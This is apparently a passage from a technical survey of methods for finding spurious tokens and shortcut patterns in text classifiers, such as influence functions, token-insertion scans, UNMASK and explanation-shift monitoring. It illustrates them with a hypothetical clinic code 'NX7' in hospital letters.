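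Combinations of words are harder to count. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy example in which the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is evenly split between the labels, but each pair determines the label. A model that memorises the pairs will get "not very good" wrong. Testing pairs as well as single tokens would find this pattern, but 20,000 tokens form about 200 million pairs. If the correction covered them all, a pair would have to appear in at least 33 documents to be flagged, even by the exact test.

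### Adding the source to the count

Counting how often each token appears with each label in each source can separate a token that only identifies a hospital from one that predicts the label within each hospital. The SHAC notes from Ding and colleagues provide realistic label rates for an example. Suppose an invented phrase with no connection to drug abuse appears in 1,000 notes from Washington and 20 from MIMIC.

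| | Washington | MIMIC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with the phrase | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Positive notes among them | 411 (41.1%) | 4 (20.0%) | 415 (40.7%) |
| Positive rate among all notes | 41.1% | 19.8% | 32.0% |

In the pooled notes, the phrase has a z-score of 5.9 and would be flagged, but its correlation with the label disappears within each hospital. A drug name would probably stay correlated with the label in both hospitals.

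For "NX7", the comparison within sources is uninformative because only one clinic prints the code. But the link between token and source is much easier to detect than the link between token and label. If half the letters share a label, six matches with it are unremarkable. Suppose the clinic wrote 3% of the letters. The chance that six randomly chosen letters all come from it is 0.03⁶, or less than one in a billion. With 20,000 tokens and 30 clinics of about that size, the hospital would make 600,000 tests, and the link would still be significant after correction for that many tests, even with only five letters.

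The table may also explain why the code appears only in positive letters. If 90% of the clinic's letters are positive, six chosen at random have a 53% chance of all being positive. The list of suspect tokens would still be long, because doctors' names, street names and diseases that only one clinic treats would pass the same test.

Lui and Baldwin (2011), in *Cross-domain Feature Selection for Language Identification*, combined the two links into one score. Their classifier had to identify the language of a document from short sequences of bytes. They scored each sequence t by

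LD(t) = IG_language(t) − IG_domain(t)

Information gain (IG) is the amount by which knowing whether a document contains a sequence t reduces uncertainty about the document's language or its domain (the collection it came from). Lui and Baldwin trained on five collections together and tested on documents from the same collections. On one of these, multilingual Reuters news, accuracy was 57.6% with all sequences, 70.5% with sequences selected by IG for language alone, and 98.6% with sequences selected by IG for language minus IG for domain. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, the selection improved some results and worsened others.

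In the clinic letters, "NX7" carries about 0.0006 bits of information about the label and 0.0030 bits about whether the letter is from the code's clinic, so its LD score is slightly negative. To save computation, Lui and Baldwin scored only the 15,000 most frequent sequences of each length and gave the rest a score of zero. A classifier that keeps only high-scoring tokens would drop the code whether its score was negative or zero, but it would also drop the names of rare diseases.

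Frequency also matters in a method that starts from a trained model. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) ranked tokens by the attention BERT paid to them, then looked for tokens that were important in one dataset but not in another. They replaced each remaining suspect with similar words and kept the suspects whose replacement changed the model's accuracy. The table gives the share of the top 50 tokens that human annotators judged to be spurious.

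| Dataset | Importance alone | Plus comparison of datasets | Plus replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets helped, but it doesn't distinguish spurious tokens from genuine ones that are specific to one subject. "Delicious", for example, is important in restaurant reviews but rare in film reviews. Wang and colleagues added the replacement step to address this problem.

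Their ranking also penalises rare tokens, because some tokens that appeared only a few times had very high importance by accident. The penalty subtracts λ/log(1 + c) from the logarithm of a token's importance, where c is the token's frequency. At the lowest λ they tested, this would divide the importance of "NX7" relative to "review" by about 5, and at the highest by about 50.

Some documents consist of parts with different origins, and each part can be treated as a source. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) examines a language model that uses the output of five software tools to predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a target. The method trains a simple word-based classifier on each tool's output separately and checks how well each classifier predicts the answer on held-out cases. The hospital could do the same with headers, body text and footers. If the headers alone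 predicted the disease, they would contain suspect tokens. But a code that appeared in only six letters would barely change the held-out score.

### From a wrong prediction back to the training letters

A developer who already has a misclassified letter can work backwards from it. Influence functions estimate how much a prediction would change if one training document were missing, without retraining the model. For one token in the bag-of-words classifier, with the other weights fixed, removing a letter that contains the token changes its weight by approximately

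(y − p) / (Σ p(1 − p) + λ)

The sum covers all training letters with the token. For "NX7" at λ = 0.1, the estimated change in weight is 0.039/0.327, or 0.12. This is close to the actual drop of 0.13, from 2.35 to 2.22, when the model is retrained on the other five letters. For "review", a letter with a predicted probability of 50% changes the weight by only about 0.0006. If the second hospital's vaccination letters contain "NX7", each of the six training letters therefore has about 200 times as much effect through the code as a letter with "review" has through that word. This method works better for rarer tokens, unlike counting.

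A list of influential letters still leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore also score the tokens within each influential document, for example by the gradient of its influence with respect to each token. They call this training-feature attribution and propose the following procedure:

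1. Assemble a validation set, preferably a small one of difficult documents.
2. For each prediction, find the most influential training documents and the tokens that make them influential.
3. Count which tokens appear unusually often, or read the highlighted documents for wider patterns.
4. Change the suspect tokens in the validation documents and check whether the predictions change.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first looked for known artefacts. Some IMDB reviews contain a numerical rating, and giving positive reviews a rating of 1 and negative reviews a rating of 10 changed 38% of a BERT classifier's predictions. Different versions of training-feature attribution put a number among the top five tokens for 48% to 99% of the test reviews. Ordinary attributions on the test reviews did so for 64% or 78%, so only some versions of the new method were better.

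They also tested MNLI models on pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, a pattern that often misleads these models. In 38% to 81% of cases, the top token appeared in both sentences of the training pair, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen token. Attributions on the test pairs can't reveal this pattern, because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

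Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the procedure to find artefacts they had not seen reported before. In a classifier for offensive tweets, "!" was a suspect token, and masking it changed 7.6% of the predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random token. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the most influential training examples often had the same sentence structure as the test question. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's predictions changed.

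In a user study, nine graduate students looked for artefacts that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They identified 47.0% of the artefacts with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with ordinary attributions and 3.7% with influential reviews alone. Each student tried each method once, so the first two figures are too imprecise to rank those two methods firmly. The planted words were also common, and the students saw only reviews that the model had misclassified.

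Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is assembling the validation set. All 100 of their IMDB test reviews contained a rating, but the hospital might not have a letter on which "NX7" misleads the classifier until the classifier is used elsewhere.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extended the method to images. To avoid the heavy computation of influence functions, they compare the gradients of the loss for a training image and a test image, and treat the training image as influential if the gradients point in similar directions. They also work through a small regression in which only one training example contains a certain feature. For a test example with only that feature, the method attributes the prediction entirely to that feature in that one training example. This resembles the "NX7" case, but the proof covers only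 a linear model with two features.

Other recent methods examine units larger than a document. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides training into ten stages and estimates how much each contributed to a spurious correlation in face photographs or online comments. Stages are too coarse for tracing a code whose six letters appear in every pass through the data. *idSCD* (2026) tests whether a whole dataset was part of a model's training data, using correlations between keywords and classes as a fingerprint. It also lists several alternatives to influence functions, including TRAK and TrackStar, that trace large models' predictions to individual documents with less computation.

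### Searching for patterns with language models

Someone has to decide in advance what to count, which is difficult for artefacts such as house style. Language models can read examples from each class and suggest wider patterns, as in the search by Ravuru and Srivastava. The features of a sparse autoencoder can also be counted instead of tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a feature that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. This feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so it may not work on text from other sources.

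If a language model is given only 200 of the clinic letters, "NX7" probably won't appear in any of them. The hospital could instead give the model the list of tokens that are unusually concentrated in one clinic's letters, with a few letters containing each token, and ask which tokens look like template codes.

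## How can one tell whether the model uses a suspect token?

Searching the training data produces a list of suspect tokens, but a token can correlate with a label without affecting the classifier's predictions. To find out whether a token affects them, developers have to examine the classifier itself, either by reading its weights or by changing a document and comparing the predictions before and after.

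In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz combine correlation with attribution. They count a prediction as relying on a shortcut when the three tokens with the highest attribution scores also rank among the 5% most associated with the predicted label. By this measure, BERT relied on shortcuts for 97.2% of its predictions on AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. But the measure would also count "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, so it can't separate artefacts from evidence. It also favours common words, because its association score depends on how often the token and the label occur together, so "review" would score about 20 times as high as "NX7".

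### Reading the weights

In a linear classifier, one can tell whether the model uses a token by checking the token's weight. A weight of 2.35 on "NX7" multiplies the odds of a positive label by 10.5 in any letter that contains it.

The difficulty is that many rare tokens have large weights by chance. According to *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), the weight of an uninformative token in a simple linear classifier varies around zero with a variance of at least

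(1/D) × (1/p − 1)

where D is the number of training documents and p is the token's frequency. For a token in 3,200 of 8,000 letters, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.014. For a token in six letters, it is 0.41. Among 1,000 meaningless tokens that rare, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a weight above 1.1, although the formula assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for six letters. The classifier does use these tokens, so the weights are not false alarms, but someone still has to work out which of them are meaningless.

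### Inserting and deleting the token

In a transformer, developers can measure the code's effect directly:

1. Take letters of both labels that don't contain the code, and record the classifier's log-odds for each.
2. Insert the code where the template would print it, and change nothing else.
3. Record the log-odds again and average the differences.
4. Repeat with control tokens, such as an invented code that appears in no training letter.

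The control matters because a classifier may react to any unfamiliar code. If "QZ4" shifts the predictions as much as "NX7" does, the model has learned something about codes in general, as the models trained with planted dates did.

Deletion removes the token from letters that contain it, but there are only six such letters. Insertion can add the token to all the others. It also creates negative letters that contain the token. The collection has none of these, and they are the letters on which the token would cause errors.

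Log-odds are a better measure of a token's effect than probabilities, because a probability already near 100% can rise only slightly. In the bag-of-words classifier, inserting "NX7" adds 2.35 to the log-odds of every letter. The same increase raises the probability from 5% to 36% in one letter, from 50% to 91% in another, and only from 95% to 99.5% in a third.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use the same average to measure the strength of a shortcut without labels:

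mean shift = (1/N) × Σ [logit f(x with the token) − logit f(x without it)]

Here f is the predicted probability, logit converts it to log-odds, and N is the number of documents. Under certain conditions, this shift provably depends only on how common each version of the shortcut is in each class of the training data. The edit must change only the shortcut, and the edited text must still resemble the training data. Within each class, the shortcut must be unrelated to the real evidence, and each version must occur with both labels. "NX7" fails the last condition because no negative letter contains it. The shift still measures how much the classifier relies on it, but doesn't estimate a finite association in the data.

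If the classifier is a language model that samples its answers, two runs on the same letter can differ by chance, so one comparison isn't enough. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) therefore compares the distribution of answers before and after the change.

### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Developers can run the insertion test on every token in the training letters, including those that appear in no validation letter. They have to take the list of tokens from the letters, not from the model's vocabulary, which probably contains only pieces of "NX7".

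In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) scanned BERT more exhaustively. They replaced every word in roughly 1,000 texts, one at a time, with each of about 30,000 words, and measured the share of correct predictions that each substitute could overturn. This took 197 hours of GPU time for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews.

Almost every word changed some predictions when it was substituted for another word in the text. The average word could change the prediction for 9.1% of the news items and 16.2% of the reviews, and the top 0.1% of words could do so for at least 38.7% and 49.4% respectively. A few changed predictions are therefore no evidence that a token is special. These rates are high partly because a word was counted if it changed the prediction in any position, and partly because each substitution also removed a word, which may have been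 the main evidence for the original prediction. Inserting a token in one fixed position avoids both problems.

It also takes far less time. Testing 20,000 tokens in 100 letters requires two million predictions. The times that Xu and colleagues report imply a speed of about 2,000 short texts a second. Letters are longer, so if the model processes them at a quarter of that speed, the scan would take a little over an hour.

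To save time on their larger search, Xu and colleagues masked one position at a time and calculated the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mask's vector. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between a word's vector and the mask's vector estimates the word's effect, so one gradient is enough to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. They then tested the most promising substitutions on the classifier and stopped after a run of failures. The results were close to those of the full scan. This method is harder to apply to a code that the model splits into several pieces, because the code has no single vector.

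A first pass that takes little compute can also narrow the list. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) scanned embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that software can compare their meaning. They looked for "sticky" tokens, which pull the similarity of any two sentences towards a typical value when inserted repeatedly. They tried each token at the start, at the end and at random positions in a small sample of sentences, kept the top 2%, and tested those on many more. In one model, this reduced 23,699 tokens to 474 and then to 21. Across 40 models, they found 868 sticky tokens.

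Many of the sticky tokens were special markers or fragments of foreign words. Such tokens can disturb a language model whatever the hospital's letters contain, so a large shift in the scan doesn't prove that the classifier learned the effect from the six letters. One could check this by training a second classifier on the same letters with the code deleted and repeating the insertion test. The comparison would need several random seeds, because two training runs on identical data also differ. Bastings and colleagues made a similar comparison between models trained with and without planted tokens.

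The scan ranks tokens by influence, so symptom words will also be near the top. Combining it with the search by source from the previous section would shorten the list to influential tokens concentrated in one clinic.

### Edits that mislead

Deleting or masking words can shift predictions even if the words don't matter. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain-scan classifier that changes its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

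bias = Σ q × log(q/p)

The sum is over the classes, where q is a class's share of predictions on masked inputs and p is its share on complete inputs. If masking random words raised the share of positive predictions from 50% to 70%, the bias would be 0.08. It would be 0 if the shares stayed the same.

Their correction adds a small linear layer to the model's outputs, with only six parameters for two classes, and trains it to recover the original predictions from masked inputs. It may overcorrect, since some masked inputs have lost real evidence and should get a different prediction. The bias is probably small when developers delete one code from a long letter, and deleting random tokens as a control would reveal it. The bias matters more when they delete a whole template.

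Replacing a token with a language model's guess makes the text more natural, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that a highly predictable word always gets an importance near zero, because the language model puts the same word back. Boilerplate in a clinic template is highly predictable. Across six measures and three datasets, the paper found no evidence that the method was better than deleting the word.

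*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) compared masking tokens with replacing them using a language model in hate-speech detection. The two methods gave different values but the same overall trends, and masking was faster. The paper suggests using masking to choose which texts and tokens to test with the slower replacement method.

Tokens that act only together are harder to find. In one test by Bastings and colleagues, a planted token determined the label only if a second token was also present, so inserting either one alone would reveal nothing. If a classifier reacts to "NX7" only below the clinic's header, a scan of single tokens will miss the effect. Testing all 200 million pairs isn't practical, but developers can insert the whole header block and then remove parts of it. They can also limit the search to tokens that appear in the same letters, since ten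 template tokens form only 45 pairs.

### UNMASK: from patterns to a test of the model

Insertion works for tokens, but not for patterns such as a long sentence or repeated words. The UNMASK method of Ravuru and Srivastava covers both, provided that a program can check for the pattern. It has six steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and suggests up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each one as a rule that a program can run, such as "the second sentence contains 'never', 'no' or 'not'".
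2. **Check the rules.** Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and the method merges duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 rules to 172.
3. **Replicate the correlation.** Each rule must be significantly associated with a label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%, with a correction for the number of tests. The method keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.
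4. **Screen the model.** Among examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, the model must predict the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o removes the pattern with as few changes as possible while keeping the meaning. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the original label.
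6. **Compare the predictions.** The probability of the associated label must fall by more than three percentage points on average, and a paired t-test must be significant at the 1% level.

The screen uses examples whose label contradicts the pattern because, when the two agree, a correct prediction could come from real evidence. It can't prove that the model relies on the pattern, since those examples may be unusual in other ways, so the edits follow. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

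All ten MNLI patterns passed the screen on both models. The edits then confirmed nine in BERT and six in RoBERTa, the same ones for all three random seeds. The table shows five of the ten.

| Pattern in the sentence pair | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
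| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. However, BERT's probability fell almost as much in that row, which had only 27 pairs, as it did for negation, which had 421. They calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so the result for BERT is better described as inconclusive. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence for their claim, because RoBERTa's predictions changed by less than three points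 for three patterns that BERT relied on.

The confirmed effects are also upper limits. If an example contained several patterns, the edit removed them all at once, so another pattern may have caused part of the change.

On film reviews, the method found ten patterns in each of two collections, SST-2 and IMDB, all of them sentiment words such as "excellent" and "worst". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 points. GPT-4o had to rephrase the reviews to remove such words, without just swapping in synonyms, while keeping the sentiment. The result therefore means that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, though it may still have used them. A test that simply deleted the words might have flagged them, so edits that keep the meaning can help to separate evidence from artefacts, although this test used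 only one model and one seed.

The separation isn't perfect. In CivilComments, both models relied on all ten patterns. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them lowered the probability of a toxic label by about 66 percentage points. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so either the models miss hostility expressed in other words, or the edits made the comments milder. The reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label, which favours the first explanation.

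### What the confirmed patterns achieve in training

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to retrain the models. One test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer. A product of experts did best on HANS. This method trains the main model alongside a small one that is given only the patterns, so the main model gains less from learning them. DFR did best on CivilComments, using the rules to define its balanced groups. The table gives percentages, with worst-group accuracy measured over 16 combinations of label and identity.

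| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Best method with UNMASK's patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | BERT | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| HANS, accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | BERT | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | RoBERTa | 55.7 | 72.1 |

BERT gained 12.58 points on HANS, but its score varied by 4.4 points between seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava compare their CivilComments results with the 70.1% that an earlier study reached using DFR and hand-labelled groups. The automatic rules thus replaced the manual labels without a loss. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

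These figures come from the best of several methods. DFR did poorly on MNLI, and the product of experts gained much less than DFR on CivilComments. Results also depended on where the patterns came from. With DFR, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8% using UNMASK's rules and 68.2% using single tokens that had passed the same statistical checks. With the product of experts, a plain list of correlated tokens did better than UNMASK, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

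### Why UNMASK would miss the clinic code

The prompt specifies patterns that recur in at least a few examples of a batch. With only about four "NX7" letters in a sample of 5,000, two would rarely be in the same batch of 40. The appendix also sets a minimum of five occurrences, which "NX7" would probably not reach in the 70% of the sample used for the first test. Even if all six letters were in that 70%, their p-value would be about 0.016, while the cut-off in the MNLI run was 0.004.

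The hospital could write its own rule for "NX7" and start at the later steps. The screen wouldn't work, because no negative letter contains the code. The paired test would have only six letters, so the average fall in probability would have to be at least 1.65 times its standard deviation to be significant. Inserting the code into other letters avoids both problems. It is also cheaper, although one full run of UNMASK on MNLI cost only $9.54 in language-model fees, most of it for the edits.

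### Comparing importance across datasets

Wang and colleagues run the same BERT classifier on two datasets. In each dataset, they average the attention to each token, weighted by the classifier's confidence in its prediction. They suspect the tokens for which these averages differ most between the datasets.

Replacing suspect tokens with similar words tests the model directly. For example, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a kitchen review turned a negative prediction into a positive one. But "NX7" has no synonyms, so the hospital would have to delete it instead.

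To test the method on known artefacts, the researchers had a classifier tell surgeons from physicians in biographies selected so that gender predicted occupation. Six of the method's top ten tokens were gendered words, and its top 50 included 9 of the 12 on a list made in advance. In review classifiers, masking the suspect tokens that human annotators had confirmed had little effect. Retraining a kitchen-review model with those tokens masked raised its score on film reviews from 71.5% to 72.8%, while masking them only at test time barely changed the score.

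Ravuru and Srivastava object that the comparison works only if at least one dataset lacks the artefact. The artefact often appears in every dataset when annotators followed similar instructions, and hospitals can share templates too.

The method can also make a spurious token look like genuine evidence, because it measures the same model's behaviour on both datasets. If the second hospital prints "NX7" on its vaccination letters, the classifier will probably respond to the code there too, even though it causes errors. Fomin's coefficient retention avoids this by retraining the classifier without one dataset.

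## What can be checked on unlabelled documents from a new source?

Suppose the second hospital sends 2,000 unlabelled letters. Of these, 60 (3%) come from its vaccination clinic and carry the code "NX7", which has a weight of 2.35 in the classifier. The developers can check how the new letters differ from the old ones and which predictions depend on those differences, but not whether the predictions are right.

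### Comparing vocabularies

The simplest check is to count how many old and new letters contain each token. The share of letters containing "NX7" rose from 0.06% to 3%, a difference of about 16 standard errors. This is well above the threshold of about 4.7 for testing 20,000 tokens, so the check flags the code. If the code were rarer at the second hospital, the check could miss it, because an exact test needs at least 13 new letters containing the code to flag it.

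The list of changed tokens will also include the names of the new hospital, its doctors and its street. A bag-of-words classifier has no weight for a token that never appeared in training, so the developers can drop most of these names from the list. Dropping them is less safe with a transformer, which may split an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces that affect its prediction.

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) scores each document as a whole, in order to predict how well a model will perform on it. One of its three measures is vocabulary drift:

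vocabulary drift = −(1/n) × Σ log P(word)

The sum covers the document's n content words, and P(word) is a word's share of all content words in the training documents. A document full of rare words gets a high score, but one code makes little difference. In a letter with 200 content words, "NX7" adds 12.5 to the sum and "review" adds 6.2, so replacing "review" with "NX7" raises the score by only 0.03.

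### Telling old letters from new

A second classifier can look for differences across many tokens at once. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new documents, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to tell old from new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part, which should be close to 50% if both groups come from the same distribution.

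With 2,000 letters in the test set, an accuracy above 51.8% would be significant at the 5% level. The second classifier would almost certainly exceed that on letters from two hospitals, because the letterheads alone distinguish them. The tokens it weights most heavily are more informative than its accuracy, but most will be names and headers.

The test may still miss the code after those tokens are removed. If "NX7" were the only remaining difference, even a perfect second classifier would average 51.5% accuracy, because 97% of the new letters would look like old ones. Counting individual tokens is better for finding a rare code, while the second classifier is better for finding a difference spread over many words, such as house style.

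Neither check uses the original classifier, so a large difference may have no effect on its predictions.

### Explanation shift

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing attributions instead of inputs. They define explanation shift as

d(S(f, X), S(f, X′))

where S(f, X) is the set of attributions for model f on the old data X, X′ is the new data, and d is a measure of the distance between two distributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, a longer paper with the same main title, turned this into a test. They compute attributions for validation examples and new examples, then train a second classifier to tell the two groups of attributions apart. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference in how the model uses its inputs. If the AUC is higher, the second classifier's weights indicate which features changed.

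Their main synthetic example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a target equal to their product plus a little noise. The features are independent in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each feature's own distribution stays the same. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on the old data and drew 50,000 examples of each kind. They compared the old and new distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test detected no change in the features themselves (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but it did detect a change in their SHAP attributions (p-values of about 10⁻¹⁵³ and 10⁻¹⁴⁸).

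Another example shows when attributions help. The researchers shifted a feature that had no connection with the target. The inputs changed, but the attributions and predictions did not, which is the desired result when the change is something like a new street name.

In the other, the model added two features together, and the new data swapped their ranges. The distribution of predictions stayed the same while the attributions changed. Something similar could happen at the second hospital if fewer letters mentioned symptoms but more contained the code. The share of positive predictions might not move, even though more of them were now due to "NX7".

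*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the method with other tests as the shift grows. The table gives the correlation between each test's output and the size of the shift, so 1 is ideal. The first column of results uses a synthetic shift in correlation like the one above. The other two use US income data, with a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data.

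| What the test compares | Synthetic shift | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Order of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attributions, with a second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

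Explanation shift did well throughout, but on the income data the simplest input test did just as well. The synthetic comparison probably also favours attributions, because the second classifier for attributions was a logistic regression, and a logistic regression given only the raw features can't detect a change in their correlation.

The advantage is even smaller for the clinic's bag-of-words classifier. Under the linear SHAP formula, switching to attributions only rescales each token's input by its weight. This removes tokens with no weight and makes heavily weighted ones easier for a penalised second classifier to use, but it adds no other information. The list would still mix "NX7" with any symptom more common at the second hospital.

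Explanation shift also can't detect a change in the link between text and label when the text stays the same. The 2022 paper presents the method as a way to detect and quantify drops in performance, but in 2023 Mougan and colleagues said it could not predict them.

### Few tests on text

All these experiments used tables of numbers and categories, and both papers by Mougan and colleagues leave open whether the method is useful for text. Later work has not settled the question. *FMMO* (2026) also monitors attributions on tree-based models. It uses SHAP because random variation in LIME's explanations could look like a change in the data. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), attribution methods can be sensitive to shifts, so their results on changed data may be unreliable.

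Commercial software has offered attribution monitoring for several years. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a tool that ranks features by attribution in the training data and in new data, then compares the two rankings. Its score, NDCG, is 1 when the rankings match, and it is the measure with the lowest scores on the income data in the table above. NDCG depends mostly on features that were important in training, so "NX7" could rise from near the bottom of the ranking to 50th place and hardly change the score.

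*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tests a method that monitors the documents themselves. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions about restaurant reviews, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. When the share of reviews mentioning it rose from 52% to 88%, the method detected the change faster than the other practical methods and only slightly slower than a detector given the answer in advance. That change is much larger than a code going from appearing in almost no letters to appearing in 3% of them, and the method doesn't check whether a classifier uses the concept.

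### Finding shortcut patterns with a second dataset

*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) combines attributions with documents from another distribution. The method starts with 1,000 documents from the original dataset and masks each document's tokens one at a time, from least to most important by integrated gradients, until the prediction changes. The tokens left just before the change form a pattern, such as "don't" and "like" for a negative prediction.

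The method then calculates the pattern's generality, which is the share of new documents containing these tokens that the model gives the pattern's label. This needs no labels. To count as a shortcut, a pattern must have

- a generality above 50%
- a precision above 70% on the original data, meaning that the model is usually right when it predicts the pattern's label for documents with these tokens
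- an F1 on new documents with these tokens at least five points below the F1 on all new documents.

The last condition requires labels for the new documents. Haraguchi and colleagues tested RoBERTa models on sentence-pair tasks and sentiment. For sentiment, the original data were tweets and the new data were Amazon reviews. The table lists some of the patterns they found.

| Pattern | Predicted label | Generality | Difference in F1 (points) |
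|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" | Negative | 97.5% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" | Positive | 96.2% | −7.2 |
| "never" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" in the second sentence | Neutral | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| "not" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 55.0% | −55.6 |

These results don't support Haraguchi and colleagues' use of generality as a stand-in for severity. "Not" has the lowest generality and by far the largest drop, while "worst" and "Excellent" have similar generality and very different drops. A word can also have high generality because it is good evidence, since most reviews containing "worst" probably are negative. Without labels, the method measures how consistently a pattern goes with a prediction, which is a weak guide to the harm the pattern does.

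Checks can also miss rare codes. A random sample of 1,000 from the 8,000 training letters has about a 45% chance of including none of the six that contain "NX7". The researchers also excluded patterns found in fewer than 100 new documents, which rules out "NX7" because it appears in only 60.

### Checking whether the words fit the label

Another approach is to check whether the words behind a prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, with a method called TOKI. TOKI collects the words that contributed most to correct predictions on the training data, uses word vectors to group them by meaning, and keeps the groups close to the class name as keywords.

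For each new prediction, TOKI counts an important word as related if the most similar word in the training list is a keyword. It marks the prediction as trustworthy if the related words have at least as much total attribution as the unrelated ones.

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI's verdicts with human judgements on about 8,000 predictions. For two of the five datasets, they derived the human judgements from words that annotators had highlighted, counting a prediction as trustworthy if at least half of its important words were among them. The baseline used the model's confidence and counted any prediction below 90% as untrustworthy. The table gives results for TOKI with LIME.

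| Dataset | Share judged trustworthy | Accuracy, confidence | Accuracy, TOKI | Untrustworthy predictions found by TOKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 86.9% | 77.1% | 93.0% | 63.8% |
| Mental-health posts | 62.0% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 64.0% | 93.3% | 66.1% |
| Software issues | 98.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 68.9% |
| Six mixed datasets | 92.2% | 86.1% | 92.2% | 73.7% |

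The abstract says that TOKI's accuracy is 142% higher than the baseline's, but the gain in these figures is between 1% and 46%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because calling every prediction trustworthy would be 98.0% accurate on the software issues, which is higher than TOKI's accuracy. The last column is better evidence for the method, since confidence detected only 20.0% of the untrustworthy predictions on the software issues and 10.5% on the mixed datasets.

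Tung and colleagues suggest using TOKI to monitor a classifier in use. Calculating it doesn't require labels, but their experiments covered only predictions already known from labels to be correct, so they didn't test how well it works when some predictions are wrong.

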